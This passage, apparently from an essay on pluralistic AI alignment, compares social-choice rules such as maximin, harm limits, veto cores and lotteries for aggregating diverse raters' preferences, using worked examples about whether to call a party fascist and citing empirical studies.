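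The researchers tested this on a model with 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different tastes in style. They first tried a single reward model for everybody. When the groups were the same size, it predicted 67 per cent of one group's choices and 70 per cent of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, it predicted 72 per cent of the majority's choices and 42 per cent of the minority's, which is worse than chance.

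They then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model, again with GPT-4 as the judge. With one pair of groups, the maximin model won 57.5 per cent of comparisons by the majority's taste and 60 per cent by the minority's. A model trained with a single reward model on data with a ten-to-one majority won 55 and 45 per cent respectively. Results were similar for two other pairs of groups, so the minority gained a lot without any loss to the majority.

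That is encouraging, but some of these preferences were easy to combine. In a smaller experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a review can be both. An answer can't satisfy both groups if one wants the AI to call party X fascist and the other wants it to deny that the party is fascist.

Maximin training could produce a model that contradicts itself, because it uses each group's average score over all the model's answers. With the values in the table, a model that gave answer 1 and answer 2 half the time each would give both groups an average of 5.5. That is higher than the neutral answer's 5, although every reply would leave one group with a value of 1. A developer who wanted the neutral answer would have to apply the rule to each reply separately.

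Concentrating on one group at a time can also hold back everyone else. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, propose giving every group some weight, and more weight to groups that have scored poorly in recent rounds of training. They tested this on three small models that predicted how people in different countries, or in different American demographic groups, answer opinion surveys. The new weights improved the worst group's score by up to 28 per cent compared with a plain average, and in most tests the overall score was higher than under maximin. The tests did not cover writing replies that people from different groups would all have to read.

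### Harm limits in impact space

A developer who wants to limit harm needs to know what a model's choices do to each person. In August 2026, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, showed how to summarise those effects. Suppose a model has to choose between two responses, and a list of numbers, *a*, describes how they differ on various features. If the model picks the first response with probability *p*, it shifts the outcome by (*p* − ½)*a* compared with a coin toss. The average shift over all the requests a model receives is its impact, *ψ*:

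*ψ* = average of (*p* − ½)*a*

If person *n* weights the same features by *θₙ*, her gain compared with coin tosses is the weighted sum ⟨*θₙ*, *ψ*⟩. Two models with the same impact are therefore equally good for everyone, even if their internal settings differ. The possible impacts form a shape with flat sides and no dents, which the researchers call the impact space. Finding the point with the highest total gain is a standard linear programming problem. Requiring that nobody do worse than under coin tosses cuts off part of the shape.

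Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor of this kind works like extra votes for the people it protects. The best model within the limits also maximises an ordinary weighted sum:

sum over *n* of (*wₙ* + *ηₙ*)⟨*θₙ*, *ψ*⟩

Here *wₙ* is person *n*'s normal weight and *ηₙ* is her extra weight, which is zero unless she is exactly at her floor. For example, suppose the neutral answer about party X were worth 6 to everyone. The sum would still favour answer 1, by 640 to 600. If each of the forty counted one and a half times, the neutral answer would win with 720, against 660 for each of the others. A rule that no answer may leave anyone below 2 would also make the neutral answer win.

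The researchers suggest several floors. One ensures that nobody does worse than under coin tosses, and another lets each person lose up to a fixed share of the most she could have gained. Maximin is the special case in which the developer maximizes a common floor. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves a similar result for collecting preferences on a limited budget. It shows that suitable group weights can meet every group's minimum requirement while keeping the average as high as possible.

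A developer can give some raters extra weight only if it knows who made each comparison, and standard training discards that information. A developer that kept it could weight each rater's comparisons and otherwise train as usual. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this can reproduce any weighted average of the raters' preferences.

They tested their rules on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving car accidents and language model responses. The language model data came from the five-country dataset behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* and covered 2,387 people who had each made at least 20 comparisons. The researchers described the responses by 15 features, estimated how much weight each person gave each feature, and calculated how that person would fare under each rule. They didn't train a new language model.

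Gains from the language model responses varied widely under both standard RLHF and the rule that maximises the total. Both rules left some people worse off than coin tosses would have. The harm limits kept everyone above the chosen floor but lowered the average gain, and stricter floors lowered it further.

These results depend on how well 15 features capture what people want. In a separate check, weights of this kind predicted about three-quarters of the choices held back for testing. A person's worst experiences with a model could easily involve something the features leave out, such as an insult to her religion, and the floor wouldn't protect her from that.

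### Choosing between consensus statements

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) concludes that training methods based on welfare behave very differently depending on which welfare rule the developer chooses. But the rule made almost no difference in an early experiment by Bakker and colleagues, who asked small groups of people in the United Kingdom to write their opinions on political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 statements that the group might agree on. A reward model used each person's written opinion to predict how much they would agree with each draft, and a welfare rule combined these predictions to select one draft.

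The researchers mainly used the utilitarian rule, which picks the draft with the highest average predicted agreement. The drafts it picked had a higher average rating than random drafts from the same model, and the lowest rating in the group was also higher. On questions that had divided a group, everyone at least somewhat agreed with the resulting statement in 41 per cent of cases with the rule, compared with 32 per cent without it.

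Another test compared the utilitarian, product and maximin rules directly. Their results barely differed, even when the researchers measured success by the lowest rating. The only clear difference was that the utilitarian choice did better than the maximin choice on that measure, even though maximin is designed to make the lowest rating as high as possible.

This is probably largely because all the drafts were attempts at consensus. A statement that most people liked usually included some concession to the rest. In a group of four or five, one angry person also lowers the average a lot. Neither condition holds when a developer chooses between flat assertions about party X for millions of users. Still, the experiment suggests that writing better answers can matter more than choosing the right welfare rule. If someone could write an answer worth 7 to everybody, the sum, the product rule and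 maximin would all select it.

### What people choose when asked

Moore and colleagues tested whether people prefer the sum or the product. They asked American adults to choose the "best compromise" among three proposals for local health services, each affecting three groups of equal size. For example, one proposal might save two groups 101 dollars per visit and the third group 1 dollar, and another might save each group 51 dollars. The first has the higher sum, 203 to 153, but the second has a product about 13 times as large.

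Four sets of 102 people took part, with different charts to help them. When the two rules disagreed, participants chose the product rule's proposal far more often:

| Charts shown | Product rule's choice | Sum's choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Areas, which illustrate the sum | 76% | 12% |
| Volumes, which illustrate the product | 67% | 18% |
| Both | 73% | 11% |
| None | 54% | 17% |

Even a chart designed to illustrate the sum didn't persuade people to choose it. Participants also preferred the product rule to maximin when the two disagreed. The result from participants who saw no charts is less reliable, because many of them seem to have struggled with the numbers. When the sum and the product favoured the same proposal, only 42 per cent of this group chose it.

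Asking for a "compromise" probably encouraged people to look for something in the middle. They might have answered differently if asked which proposal did the most good. Moore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people preferred the highest total to maximin. They also found that, in three existing collections of moral judgments, using the sum or the product led to different decisions in at most about 1.5 per cent of cases.

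People may also favour a rule because it suits them. To prevent this, Rawls proposed a thought experiment in which people choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. He expected them to protect the worst-off. Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who is similarly ignorant of her position, but he thought she would maximise average welfare.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this in five studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four in a tree-harvesting game in which some players had much richer fields than others. An AI assistant could either help the players with the poorest fields or help those with the richest, which would harvest the most trees. Some participants chose which rule the assistant would follow before they knew which field they would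 get, and others chose afterwards.

In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were about nine times as high behind the veil, and in the next three they were two to five times as high. There was no clear effect in the fifth study, where the researchers called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed the results of each only as charts. People may need a description in words before they think about a principle in moral terms.

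The researchers also gave participants a new position and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some people had chosen to help the worst-off and would now have gained by switching. Of those who had first chosen behind the veil, 66 per cent kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position. Only about three in ten of the people who had chosen to maximise the harvest kept that choice, whether or not they had first chosen behind the veil.

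These findings support Rawls's prediction over Harsanyi's, at least in a game about trees, but they don't show that Harsanyi was wrong about what people ought to choose. Participants also had only two options, and Weidinger and colleagues note that earlier studies found support for combining a guaranteed minimum with a high total. Everyone in the game wanted more trees, so helping the worst-off meant giving them more of what everyone wanted. People who disagree about party X, however, want the model to say different things, and some of them think the other side's answer is false.

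### One person against everyone else

Under maximin, a single person with extreme preferences can determine the answer. Suppose one of the forty is so devoted to party X that answer 1 and the neutral answer are each worth only 0.5 to her, while answer 2 is worth 2. The lowest value anyone receives is now 0.5 for both answer 1 and the neutral answer, and 1 for answer 2. Maximin therefore now selects answer 2, which sixty people rank last. People would also have a reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction.

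The product rule resists this better. With the same person in the group, it still selects the neutral answer by a wide margin. But if an answer is worth exactly zero to anyone, its product is zero, so that person can block it.

Harm limits have a similar weakness. In the data on language model responses, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that most of the loss from these limits came from a few people whose preferences were very hard to accommodate. Removing one of these people from the calculation made everybody else better off.

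Protecting a very small group can be reasonable. Aggregate welfare gives a lone party member very little protection, and many people think a serious threat to her should count for more. But maximin treats someone in danger the same as someone who is impossible to please. A developer could reserve the floor for harms that outsiders can check. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a limit on how much everyone else may lose to accommodate one person.

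### Small gains at a high price

Suppose the neutral answer is so uninformative that it is worth only 2 points to everyone. Maximin still ranks it above answer 1, so the sixty lose 8 points each for the forty to gain 1 each. That seems a poor exchange if the forty were never in danger. The product rule would select answer 1. A harm limit would also select it if the floor were 1, but not if it were 2, so a small change in the floor can reduce the sixty's total by 480 points.

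Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest a more gradual limit, which they call public spirit. It permits a loss to one person if

(1 − *γ*) × her loss ≤ *γ* × the average gain

where *γ* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much people should be willing to give up for the common good. If the neutral answer is worth 2, switching to answer 1 costs each of the forty 1 point and raises the average by 4.4. The switch is allowed when *γ* is at least about 0.19. If the neutral answer is worth 5, the switch costs each of them 4 points and raises the average by only 1.4, so *γ* must be at least 0.74. The limit therefore allows the first exchange much more readily than the second, although someone still has to choose *γ*.

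Another reply is to judge how people fare over many answers, which is closer to Rawls's concern with whole lives. Suppose the same groups disagree about a hundred statements. Maximin would let each group have its way on fifty, so that everyone gets 550 points in total. This gives forty people as much influence as sixty, which the sixty could fairly question. The product rule would give the forty their way on about 38 statements, because it takes account of group size.

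### Who counts as a group

When a developer applies maximin to groups instead of individuals, the result depends on how it divides people. Suppose fifty of the hundred users are women and fifty are men, and in each group thirty prefer answer 1 and twenty prefer answer 2. Both groups average 6.4 from answer 1, 4.6 from answer 2 and 5 from the neutral answer. Maximin now selects answer 1, as the sum does. The developer could say it had put the worst-off group first, even though it had done nothing for the forty users who prefer answer 2.

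Adding more groups makes this less likely but creates a practical problem. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that a guarantee for the whole population doesn't extend to the groups within it. It also notes that learning separately for every combination of *K* overlapping groups can require up to 2^*K* learning problems. With ten groups, that would be 1,024, and many combinations would contain hardly any raters.

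Chakraborty and colleagues group raters by how they compare responses instead of by demographics. That seems better suited to contested statements, since people from the same background often disagree. But the developer still has to choose the number of groups, and every group counts equally, regardless of size. A rater may also not know which group she is in, so she can't easily object that it misrepresents her.

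Treating each person as her own group would remove the need to draw group boundaries, but few raters make enough comparisons for a developer to measure their preferences accurately. The person who appears worst-off among thousands may just be the one whose preferences the developer has measured least accurately.

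## Vetoes, proportional shares and lotteries

Maximin can let one person in a hundred decide the answer, while majority rule can leave forty with no influence. Other rules give a group power in proportion to its size. A developer could let forty people in a hundred veto forty per cent of the possible answers, or give them a forty per cent chance of getting the answer they want.

### The proportional veto core

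The economist Hervé Moulin worked out the veto approach in 1981. A group can block an answer if its members all prefer a large enough share of the available answers to it, and smaller groups need a larger share:

share of answers that every member prefers > 1 − the group's share of the population

The proportional veto core consists of the answers that no group can block. Moulin showed that if groups had more blocking power, they could sometimes together block every answer.

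The party X example has three answers, so each makes up a third of the list. The table shows the result when the sixty rank them 1, 3, 2 and the forty rank them 2, 3, 1, and what changes when the groups number seventy and thirty.

| Answer | Split of 60 to 40 | Split of 70 to 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1) "Party X is fascist" | The forty block it (67% is more than 60%) | Survives (67% is less than 70%) |
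| (2) "Party X is not fascist" | The sixty block it (67% is more than 40%) | The seventy block it (67% is more than 30%) |
| (3) Neutral | Survives (33% is less than 40%) | The seventy block it (33% is more than 30%) |

At a 60 to 40 split only the neutral answer remains, and at 70 to 30 only answer 1 does. The switch comes at one third, because the minority prefers two of the three answers to answer 1 and so needs more than a third of the population to block it. A minority of 34 people in a hundred gets the neutral answer, while a minority of 33 is left with answer 1, which is an abrupt change for a rule that is supposed to be proportional.

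The forty can't get answer 2 this way, since the sixty can always block it. A veto protects people from the answers they like least, so it suits a complaint about an answer better than a demand to hear one's own view. It resembles a right not to be called a fascist, except that it depends on the size of the group. A single party member among a hundred people can't block any answer on her own unless there are more than a hundred to choose from. The rule uses only rankings, so how much she has at stake makes no difference.

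### Vetoes over unlimited drafts

A language model can write any number of answers, so it isn't obvious what a third of them would be. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, measure shares by how often a model produces each kind of answer. Let *T* be a group in a population of *n* people, and let *μ*(*S*) be the chance that a random draft belongs to a set *S* of drafts that everyone in the group prefers to some answer. The group can block that answer if

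*μ*(*S*) > 1 − |*T*|/*n* + *ε*

The allowance *ε* makes blocking slightly harder. Without it, people might block every answer. If everyone always wanted a slightly more detailed answer, for instance, every answer would lose to another that the whole population preferred. With the allowance, at least a share *ε* of the drafts always survives.

To find a surviving answer, Chooi and colleagues use a simple procedure:

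1. A model writes a large number of drafts.
2. The developer picks a person at random and asks which of the remaining drafts she likes least.
3. The developer deletes that draft and repeats the second step with another random person until one draft is left.

This works because people always veto the remaining draft they like least. Suppose there are 101 drafts and 100 vetoes, and members of one group hold 40 of the vetoes. Whenever a member used a veto, the eventual winner was still available, so she deleted a draft she liked even less. Any drafts that the whole group prefers to the winner must therefore be among the 60 that other people vetoed, and 60 out of 101 is just short of what the group needs to block the winner.

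The result is unreliable with few drafts. With one draft of each answer about party X and two random vetoes, the neutral answer survives 48 per cent of the time, answer 1 36 per cent and answer 2 16 per cent. For an allowance of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the paper's formula requires about 10,800 drafts and nearly as many vetoes. That number is the same for a town as for a billion users, and Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

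A person could find the worst of ten thousand drafts by comparing two at a time and keeping the worse one, but the first few people would each have to make thousands of comparisons, which nobody is going to do. A model of each person could make these comparisons instead. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes each rater's taste as a weighted mix of a few shared reward models, and cites evidence that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate a new person's weights. A jury of these personal models then votes on candidate replies when a user asks a question. However, the vetoes would be predictions, and a person whose model predicted her preferences wrongly would lose her veto without knowing it.

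### Who supplies the drafts

The veto core depends heavily on what the drafting model tends to write. The forty prefer every other answer to an accusation. Leaving the allowance aside, they can block accusations only if accusations make up less than 40 per cent of the drafts. If the model wrote accusations half the time, answer 1 would survive and the sixty could block everything else.

Chooi and colleagues regard this dependence as useful. If a model writes a neutral summary 99 times in a hundred and insults a minority once, even a small minority can block the insult because it is so rare. But the minority loses this protection if the insult is common. In the earlier example, a small religion has five members among a hundred users, and the other 95 enjoy seeing it insulted. If 10 per cent of the drafts contain an insult, the five can't block those drafts, and the 95 can block the plain description.

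Freedman takes the opposite view of repeated drafts. Models tend to write clusters of similar replies, so she uses elimination voting, whose winner doesn't change when someone adds a near-copy of a reply. This stops a developer from making a reply win by adding near-copies of it, but it also discards the information that an insult is rare among the drafts. Which approach is better depends on whether the model's drafts fairly reflect what is normal.

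Choosing a fair source of drafts is difficult. Chooi and colleagues suggest taking drafts from a model that hasn't been further trained on people's preferences, since such models seem more politically moderate, or having drafts written from the viewpoints of randomly chosen users. The second option can defeat the purpose, even though it sounds democratic. If users wanted only flat verdicts on party X, 60 per cent of the drafts would be accusations and 40 per cent denials. The forty could then block nothing that mattered to them, and the result would be the same as under majority rule.

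Another proposal is to weight each answer by how much people value it. With the values in the original table, the weights would be 40 per cent for answer 1, 31 per cent for the neutral answer and 29 per cent for answer 2. The minority would then need more than 40 per cent of the population to block answer 1, instead of a third, because the majority values that answer so highly. A group of forty is exactly on that boundary, and both answer 1 and the neutral answer remain available.

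Chooi and colleagues tested several rules on 100 adults with varied backgrounds, simulated by a language model. Each simulated adult wrote one statement on a topic such as abortion and ranked all 100 statements. The researchers used each rule to choose a statement from a sample of only 20 people and 20 statements, then calculated how large an allowance that statement needed to avoid a veto by the full hundred. On abortion, the statement chosen by a veto rule needed less than 0.001, compared with 0.008 for the Borda rule, 0.06 for a random choice and 0.09 for the statement with the most first preferences. Choosing by first preferences did worse than a random choice on all six topics.

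The veto rule's success is unsurprising, since the test measured what the rule was designed to achieve. The results for statements written by a language model are more informative. When the model was given only the topic, abortion, its attempt at a common-ground statement needed an allowance of 0.01 with a mixed population and 0.28 with a conservative one. Adding descriptions of the conservative voters lowered the conservative figure to 0.11, still far above the veto rule's 0.001. The model's attempt at compromise apparently reflected assumptions about who the voters were.

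### The Habermas machine

The best-known system for writing statements of this kind is the Habermas machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024. Members of a group write their opinions on a question, and the machine produces a statement meant to express what they have in common. Chooi and colleagues describe two stages of voting. In the first, a language model writes 16 drafts, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks one. The machine repeats this until it has four winners. In the second stage, the members rank the four themselves, and the same rule picks the final statement.

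The machine uses the Schulze rule, which selects the draft that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, if there is one. If more than half of the group rank certain drafts above all the rest, the winner must be one of those drafts. Given the three answers about party X, the machine would select answer 1 whether the split was 60 to 40 or 51 to 49.

Tessler and colleagues found that groups using the machine moved closer together in their views. To check whether minorities influenced the final statements, the researchers divided members by whether they initially agreed or disagreed with a position, turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and estimated how much each opinion contributed to the final statement. Minority opinions had a noticeable weight.

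Chooi and colleagues object that this is true only on average. A minority could have plenty of influence in most groups and none in the one where it needed protection. Similarity of meaning is also an imperfect measure of influence. A statement that calls party X fascist but sympathises with its voters' complaints about housing would resemble the minority's opinions in many ways, even though the minority had lost the argument.

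The machine's drafts are at least meant to find agreement. If the minority finds all four finalists acceptable, a majority vote among them does little harm. Similarly, the choice of welfare rule made little difference in the earlier experiment by Bakker and colleagues. A guarantee matters most when the drafts are bad. Chooi and colleagues suggest replacing the Schulze rule with a veto rule, or letting the group vote only on drafts in the veto core.

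### Collective consent

A developer may not need a single winner. It could first decide which answers are acceptable and choose among them later. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, call the first decision collective consent. Each person ranks the answers and also reports which ones she accepts, and the result can include all of the answers, some of them or none. The paper, from September 2026, gives three reasons to block an answer:

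- Too few people accept it.
- It comes at a disproportionate cost to a minority.
- A clearly better answer is available, such as one that everybody accepts when this one has objectors.

Moulin's core covers only the second reason, and it can absurdly select an answer that nobody accepts. Suppose three people are choosing among four answers. Each of the first three answers is acceptable to two people and is the other person's last choice. Everyone ranks the fourth answer third and finds it unacceptable. Each person can block her last choice because she prefers three-quarters of the answers to it, and she needs to prefer only more than two-thirds. This leaves only the fourth answer.

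Dong and colleagues first change the rule so that people can help to block an answer only if they find it unacceptable. This prevents someone from vetoing an answer she could live with, but it doesn't guarantee that the surviving answers have much support. Their approval-weighted veto core does. Under this rule, a group of objectors can block an answer if

number in the group ÷ number of people who accept the answer > 1 − share of answers that every member prefers

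The group's power now grows as support for the answer falls. If more people object than accept, the left-hand side is above 1 and the objectors can block the answer, so an answer needs the support of at least half the population to survive. If everyone outside the group accepts the answer, 10 objectors in a hundred can block up to 11 per cent of the options, 25 can block up to a third and 40 can block up to two-thirds, compared with 10, 25 and 40 per cent under Moulin's rule.

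In the case of party X, the minority would need more than 25 people, instead of more than 33, to block answer 1. The neutral answer would survive only if enough of the sixty accepted it. If all sixty found it unacceptable, no answer would be left. The developer could have the model decline to answer, but that wasn't on the list, and users may object to it too.

### The CoVal data

Dong and colleagues tested how often these rules disagree using CoVal, the OpenAI dataset that supplied the parent's question about "our beliefs on being gay". It contains 1,078 invented prompts on sensitive subjects, with four answers to each. Hitzig and colleagues had a model describe different views of the ideal answer and write answers to fit each view, then picked four at random. Participants ranked the four by their own preferences and again by what would be best for the world. They could also flag any answer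 as unacceptable, and did so in about 27 per cent of the 18,384 assessments.

Dong and colleagues dropped prompts on which nobody had flagged anything and treated every unflagged answer as approved. This left 319 contests, and in 175 of them at least one answer had everyone's approval. The table shows how many contests exposed a fault in each rule.

| Rule | Passed an answer that a minority could block | Passed an answer without majority approval | Passed an answer with objectors when another had none |
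| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority approval | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| Veto core limited to objectors | 0 | 52 | 154 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 0 | 0 | 132 |
| Approval-weighted core, then a comparison of the survivors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last two rows follow from how Dong and colleagues designed the rules. The 50 and the 52 are more interesting because they show that a plain majority test and a plain veto each failed in about one contest in six. The 175 is harder to interpret, since leaving an answer unflagged can mean only that it wasn't bad enough to report, which is a low standard for approval. But the researchers had already removed the prompts that caused no objections.

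One CoVal prompt asks whether people should stop eating beef. Answer A lists considerations on both sides, B stresses personal freedom, C defends beef's place in various cultures and D says people should definitely stop. Nine of the fourteen participants flagged D, and four flagged C. One participant flagged all four answers, with the explanation "we all deserve good things", so no answer had unanimous approval.

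Majority approval and both veto cores would pass A, B and C. The final comparison in the table's last row would pass only B. That comparison ignores people who accept both answers, so it left out the thirteen participants who accepted both A and B, seven of whom preferred A and five B. The person who had flagged everything ranked B higher, and that ranking decided the result. A rule that gives special weight to objections needs a way to handle people who object to everything or misunderstand the question.

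When OpenAI used the participants' views to propose changes to its Model Spec in 2025, it avoided most of this difficulty by concentrating on preferences shared across the crowd. This is a cautious way to change written rules, but it leaves the company's existing rules in place on the questions that divided people.

### Drawing one person's preference at random

A lottery shares influence in a different way. Suppose that for each reply about party X, the developer draws one of the hundred people at random and gives the answer she likes best. Answer 1 would appear 60 per cent of the time and answer 2 would appear 40 per cent of the time. With the values in the original table, the average results are:

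- each of the sixty: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4
- each of the forty: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6

If the model always gave answer 1, these figures would be 10 and 1. The lottery's total is 568, which is 72 less than answer 1's and 68 more than the neutral answer's. The forty would be slightly better off with the neutral answer, which gives them 5 each, so they should prefer the veto core to the lottery. A minority of thirty should prefer the lottery, because it would give them an average of 3.7, compared with 1 under the veto core.

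Unlike the veto core, the lottery has no threshold. Each extra supporter makes an answer one percentage point more likely. But the lottery can't select a compromise that is nobody's first choice, so the model would never give the neutral answer, even if it were worth 9 points to everyone.

The lottery also gives every view its share of replies, however vile the view. If one user in a thousand wanted the model to praise a massacre, the model would do so in one reply in a thousand, and a popular model might answer such a question millions of times. The developer could let people veto answers first and then draw from the remaining answers. With party X, though, only the neutral answer would remain, so there would be no need for a lottery.

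### Maximal lotteries

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes a lottery with a different purpose. In a game between two developers, each picks an answer, possibly at random, and the one whose answer more people prefer wins by the difference in votes. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for picking answers that no opponent can beat on average.

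In the original example, answer 1 beats both of the others by 60 to 40, so the maximal lottery always gives it, as it would at 51 to 49. The lottery chooses at random only when majorities contradict each other. In the earlier cycle, where each answer lost to one of the others by about two to one, it gives answer 1 36 per cent of the time, answer 2 34 per cent and the neutral answer 30 per cent.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues see this adherence to majority preference as an advantage over standard training. In their example, two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. The Borda rule picks red, although a majority puts blue first. The researchers call this result counterintuitive, partly because blue would win if green weren't an option. But two of the five people rank blue last, and nobody ranks red last. The proportional veto core would also pick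 red, so anyone who wants to protect minorities may think the Borda rule's choice is right.

The same paper proves that Nash learning from human feedback, a family of newer training methods, approximates a maximal lottery. These methods train a model to write replies that people prefer to those of any rival model. A developer could adopt one for technical reasons and end up following majorities more closely than before.

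### Whether a model may answer by chance

Drawing lots is a familiar way to be fair when people have equal claims to something they can't share, such as a place in a lifeboat. An answer to a moral question is different because it tells someone what is true or right. If a model tells one person that eating meat is wrong and the next that it isn't, at least one of them has heard something false, assuming that moral claims can be true. Even if they can't be, the model is presenting the result of a draw as its own view.

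Language models already choose words partly by chance, and in Du's test the same request didn't always get the same recommendation. So a developer can't object to every random variation, but can object to letting chance reverse a verdict while the model sounds equally sure of either answer.

The lottery would be much less dishonest if the model said that people disagree and that it had picked one side's view at random. But a user who learns this has little reason to adopt the verdict, and she might reasonably ask for the other side too. She can also repeat the question. If each attempt has a 40 per cent chance of producing answer 2, she has a 92 per cent chance of seeing it at least once in five attempts, so the lottery would mostly determine which answer people see first.

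How often the developer holds the draw also matters. If it drew once for each new version of its model, everyone would get the same answer for months and consistency would be less of a problem. But the sixty could be left with answer 2 for a whole election campaign, and having had a 60 per cent chance of winning wouldn't console them much. A draw for every reply spreads gains and losses more evenly, but two people who ask the same question may get different answers. That is unacceptable when the answer has consequences for one of them, as when an AI tutor grades two pupils' essays on divorce. It matters much less when the draw only decides which of two views a model describes first.

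### Exaggeration and organised false reports

All of these results assume that people report their preferences honestly. In the 1970s Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a rule doesn't use chance and any of three or more options can win, then either one person always gets her way or someone can sometimes gain by lying. But rules differ a good deal in how much a lie can achieve. The table assumes the original values, with the sixty reporting honestly.

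| Rule | What the forty can gain by lying | Fake supporters the forty need for answer 2 to win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority rule | Nothing | 21 |
| Highest total | Answer 2, if each reports 15 for it instead of 10 | 21, or fewer if they exaggerate |
| Borda rule | The neutral answer, if they pretend to like it best | 21 |
| Maximin | Answer 2, if one of them exaggerates enough | 1, if it exaggerates enough |
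| Veto core with three answers | Nothing | 81 |
| Drawing one person at random | Nothing | No number is certain; 21 raise the chance from 40 to 50% |

People gain most from exaggerating under rules that use the strength of their preferences. Maximin is the most vulnerable of these, because one person's exaggeration can be enough to change the result. Feffer and colleagues showed that when everyone's preferences are averaged, strategic reports can lead to the majority winning every dispute. Under a random draw, nobody gains by lying, because the person whose name is drawn gets whatever she reported as her favourite and the other reports have no effect.

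The veto core limits what a group can gain to roughly what its size would justify, but people can still manipulate the procedure for finding an answer. Suppose three drafts are left, one of each answer, and Ann and then Bob have the last two vetoes. Ann ranks the answers 1, 3, 2 and Bob ranks them 3, 1, 2. If Ann honestly deletes answer 2, Bob will delete answer 1 and answer 3, the neutral one, will win. If she deletes answer 3 instead, Bob will delete answer 2 and her favourite will win. She would need to know Bob's ranking to do this, which is unlikely when the developer picks people at random from a large population.

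Under collective consent, people can use a cruder tactic, which is to call an answer unacceptable when they merely dislike it. They have a reason to do so because an objection carries more weight than a low ranking. Suppose only thirty of the forty really can't accept answer 1. Under the veto core limited to objectors, it survives. If the other ten pretend to object, the forty together can block it. The sixty couldn't retaliate by objecting to the neutral answer, because they would need to prefer more than 40 per cent of the answers to it and they prefer only one of the three. Under the approval-weighted core, the sixty could block the neutral answer, and then no answer would pass. Dong and colleagues assume truthful reports and leave incentives to later work.

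Fake participants can distort any rule that counts people. Under the veto core, the forty would need many fake supporters to win outright, but the sixty would need only 21 to push the forty below a third of the total and get answer 1. A developer that recruits and pays its own raters can check who they are, but one that learns from users' ratings has much less protection against an organised campaign by a party's supporters or opponents.

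Voters who lie can manipulate the result, and so can the developer. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, argues that whoever designs the system decides whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and can slant these decisions by including only allies, asking loaded questions or drawing group boundaries to suit one side. Baum adds that society's combined values can't settle these decisions, because nobody knows what the combined values are until the decisions have been made.

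A developer that had already seen the hundred users' preferences could get answer 1 by announcing majority rule, or the neutral answer by announcing the veto core, even if everyone reported their preferences truthfully. With a veto rule, it could also influence the result by changing the mix of drafts. The obvious safeguard is to publish the rule, the source of the drafts and the method of choosing raters before collecting any rankings.

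## Avoiding a single choice: neutral, many-sided and personalised answers

A developer that doesn't want to choose between majority rule and a veto could train its model to take no side on party X, to set out what each side thinks, or to give each user the view she already favours.

Much of the vocabulary for these designs comes from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. It is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model can answer faithfully from a given viewpoint. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some population would, which for party X is much the same as drawing one user's preference at random. Sorensen and colleagues don't include neutrality among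 these types, and they accept that pluralism may never be completely neutral.

| Design | What a user hears when she asks whether party X is fascist |
| --- | --- |
| Neutral | "X does not fit either label", or that the model takes no position |
| Range of views | The case for the label, the case against it, and any other reasonable view |
| Fitted to the user | "Party X is fascist" if she favours that view, and "Party X is not fascist" if she favours the opposite one |

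### The case for not taking sides

The liberal argument for neutrality starts from the influence a model can have. A columnist who calls party X fascist is one voice among many, but a model that answers hundreds of millions of people could change what a whole country thinks. On a contested question, there is no agreed way to show that such a change is for the better. People are also entitled to form their own political opinions. On this view, whoever has this much influence shouldn't use it to favour one side.

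OpenAI (2025) relied on the claim about forming opinions in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec. It called forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy" and added that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes an experiment suggesting that language models can influence how people intend to vote. In early 2024, Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues had people talk about politics with several models. The researchers told the models to include their own "subjective thoughts" but didn't tell them to persuade anyone. People of all political orientations became more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. Those models are now old, and people don't always vote the way they say they will, but two points can decide a close election.

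The argument is weaker for a model that has few users or is easy to replace. Developers can also use it to decide what to avoid, but not to work out what a neutral answer would look like, which is harder.

### Neutral answers are still answers

The neutral answer, "X does not fit either label", is one of the three that the hundred users rank, so giving it for the sake of the forty still lets a minority override the majority. The sixty prefer answer 1 ("Party X is fascist"), and it won't console them to hear that the company has stayed out of the dispute. A historian who thinks the party is plainly fascist would say the neutral answer is false.

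OpenAI's 2025 rules described refusing to discuss a polarising topic as a form of agenda, because it implicitly endorses the status quo. Silence about party X probably helps the party if it is in government and voters are wondering whether to fear it, but leaves the accusation unanswered if every newspaper already calls the party fascist.

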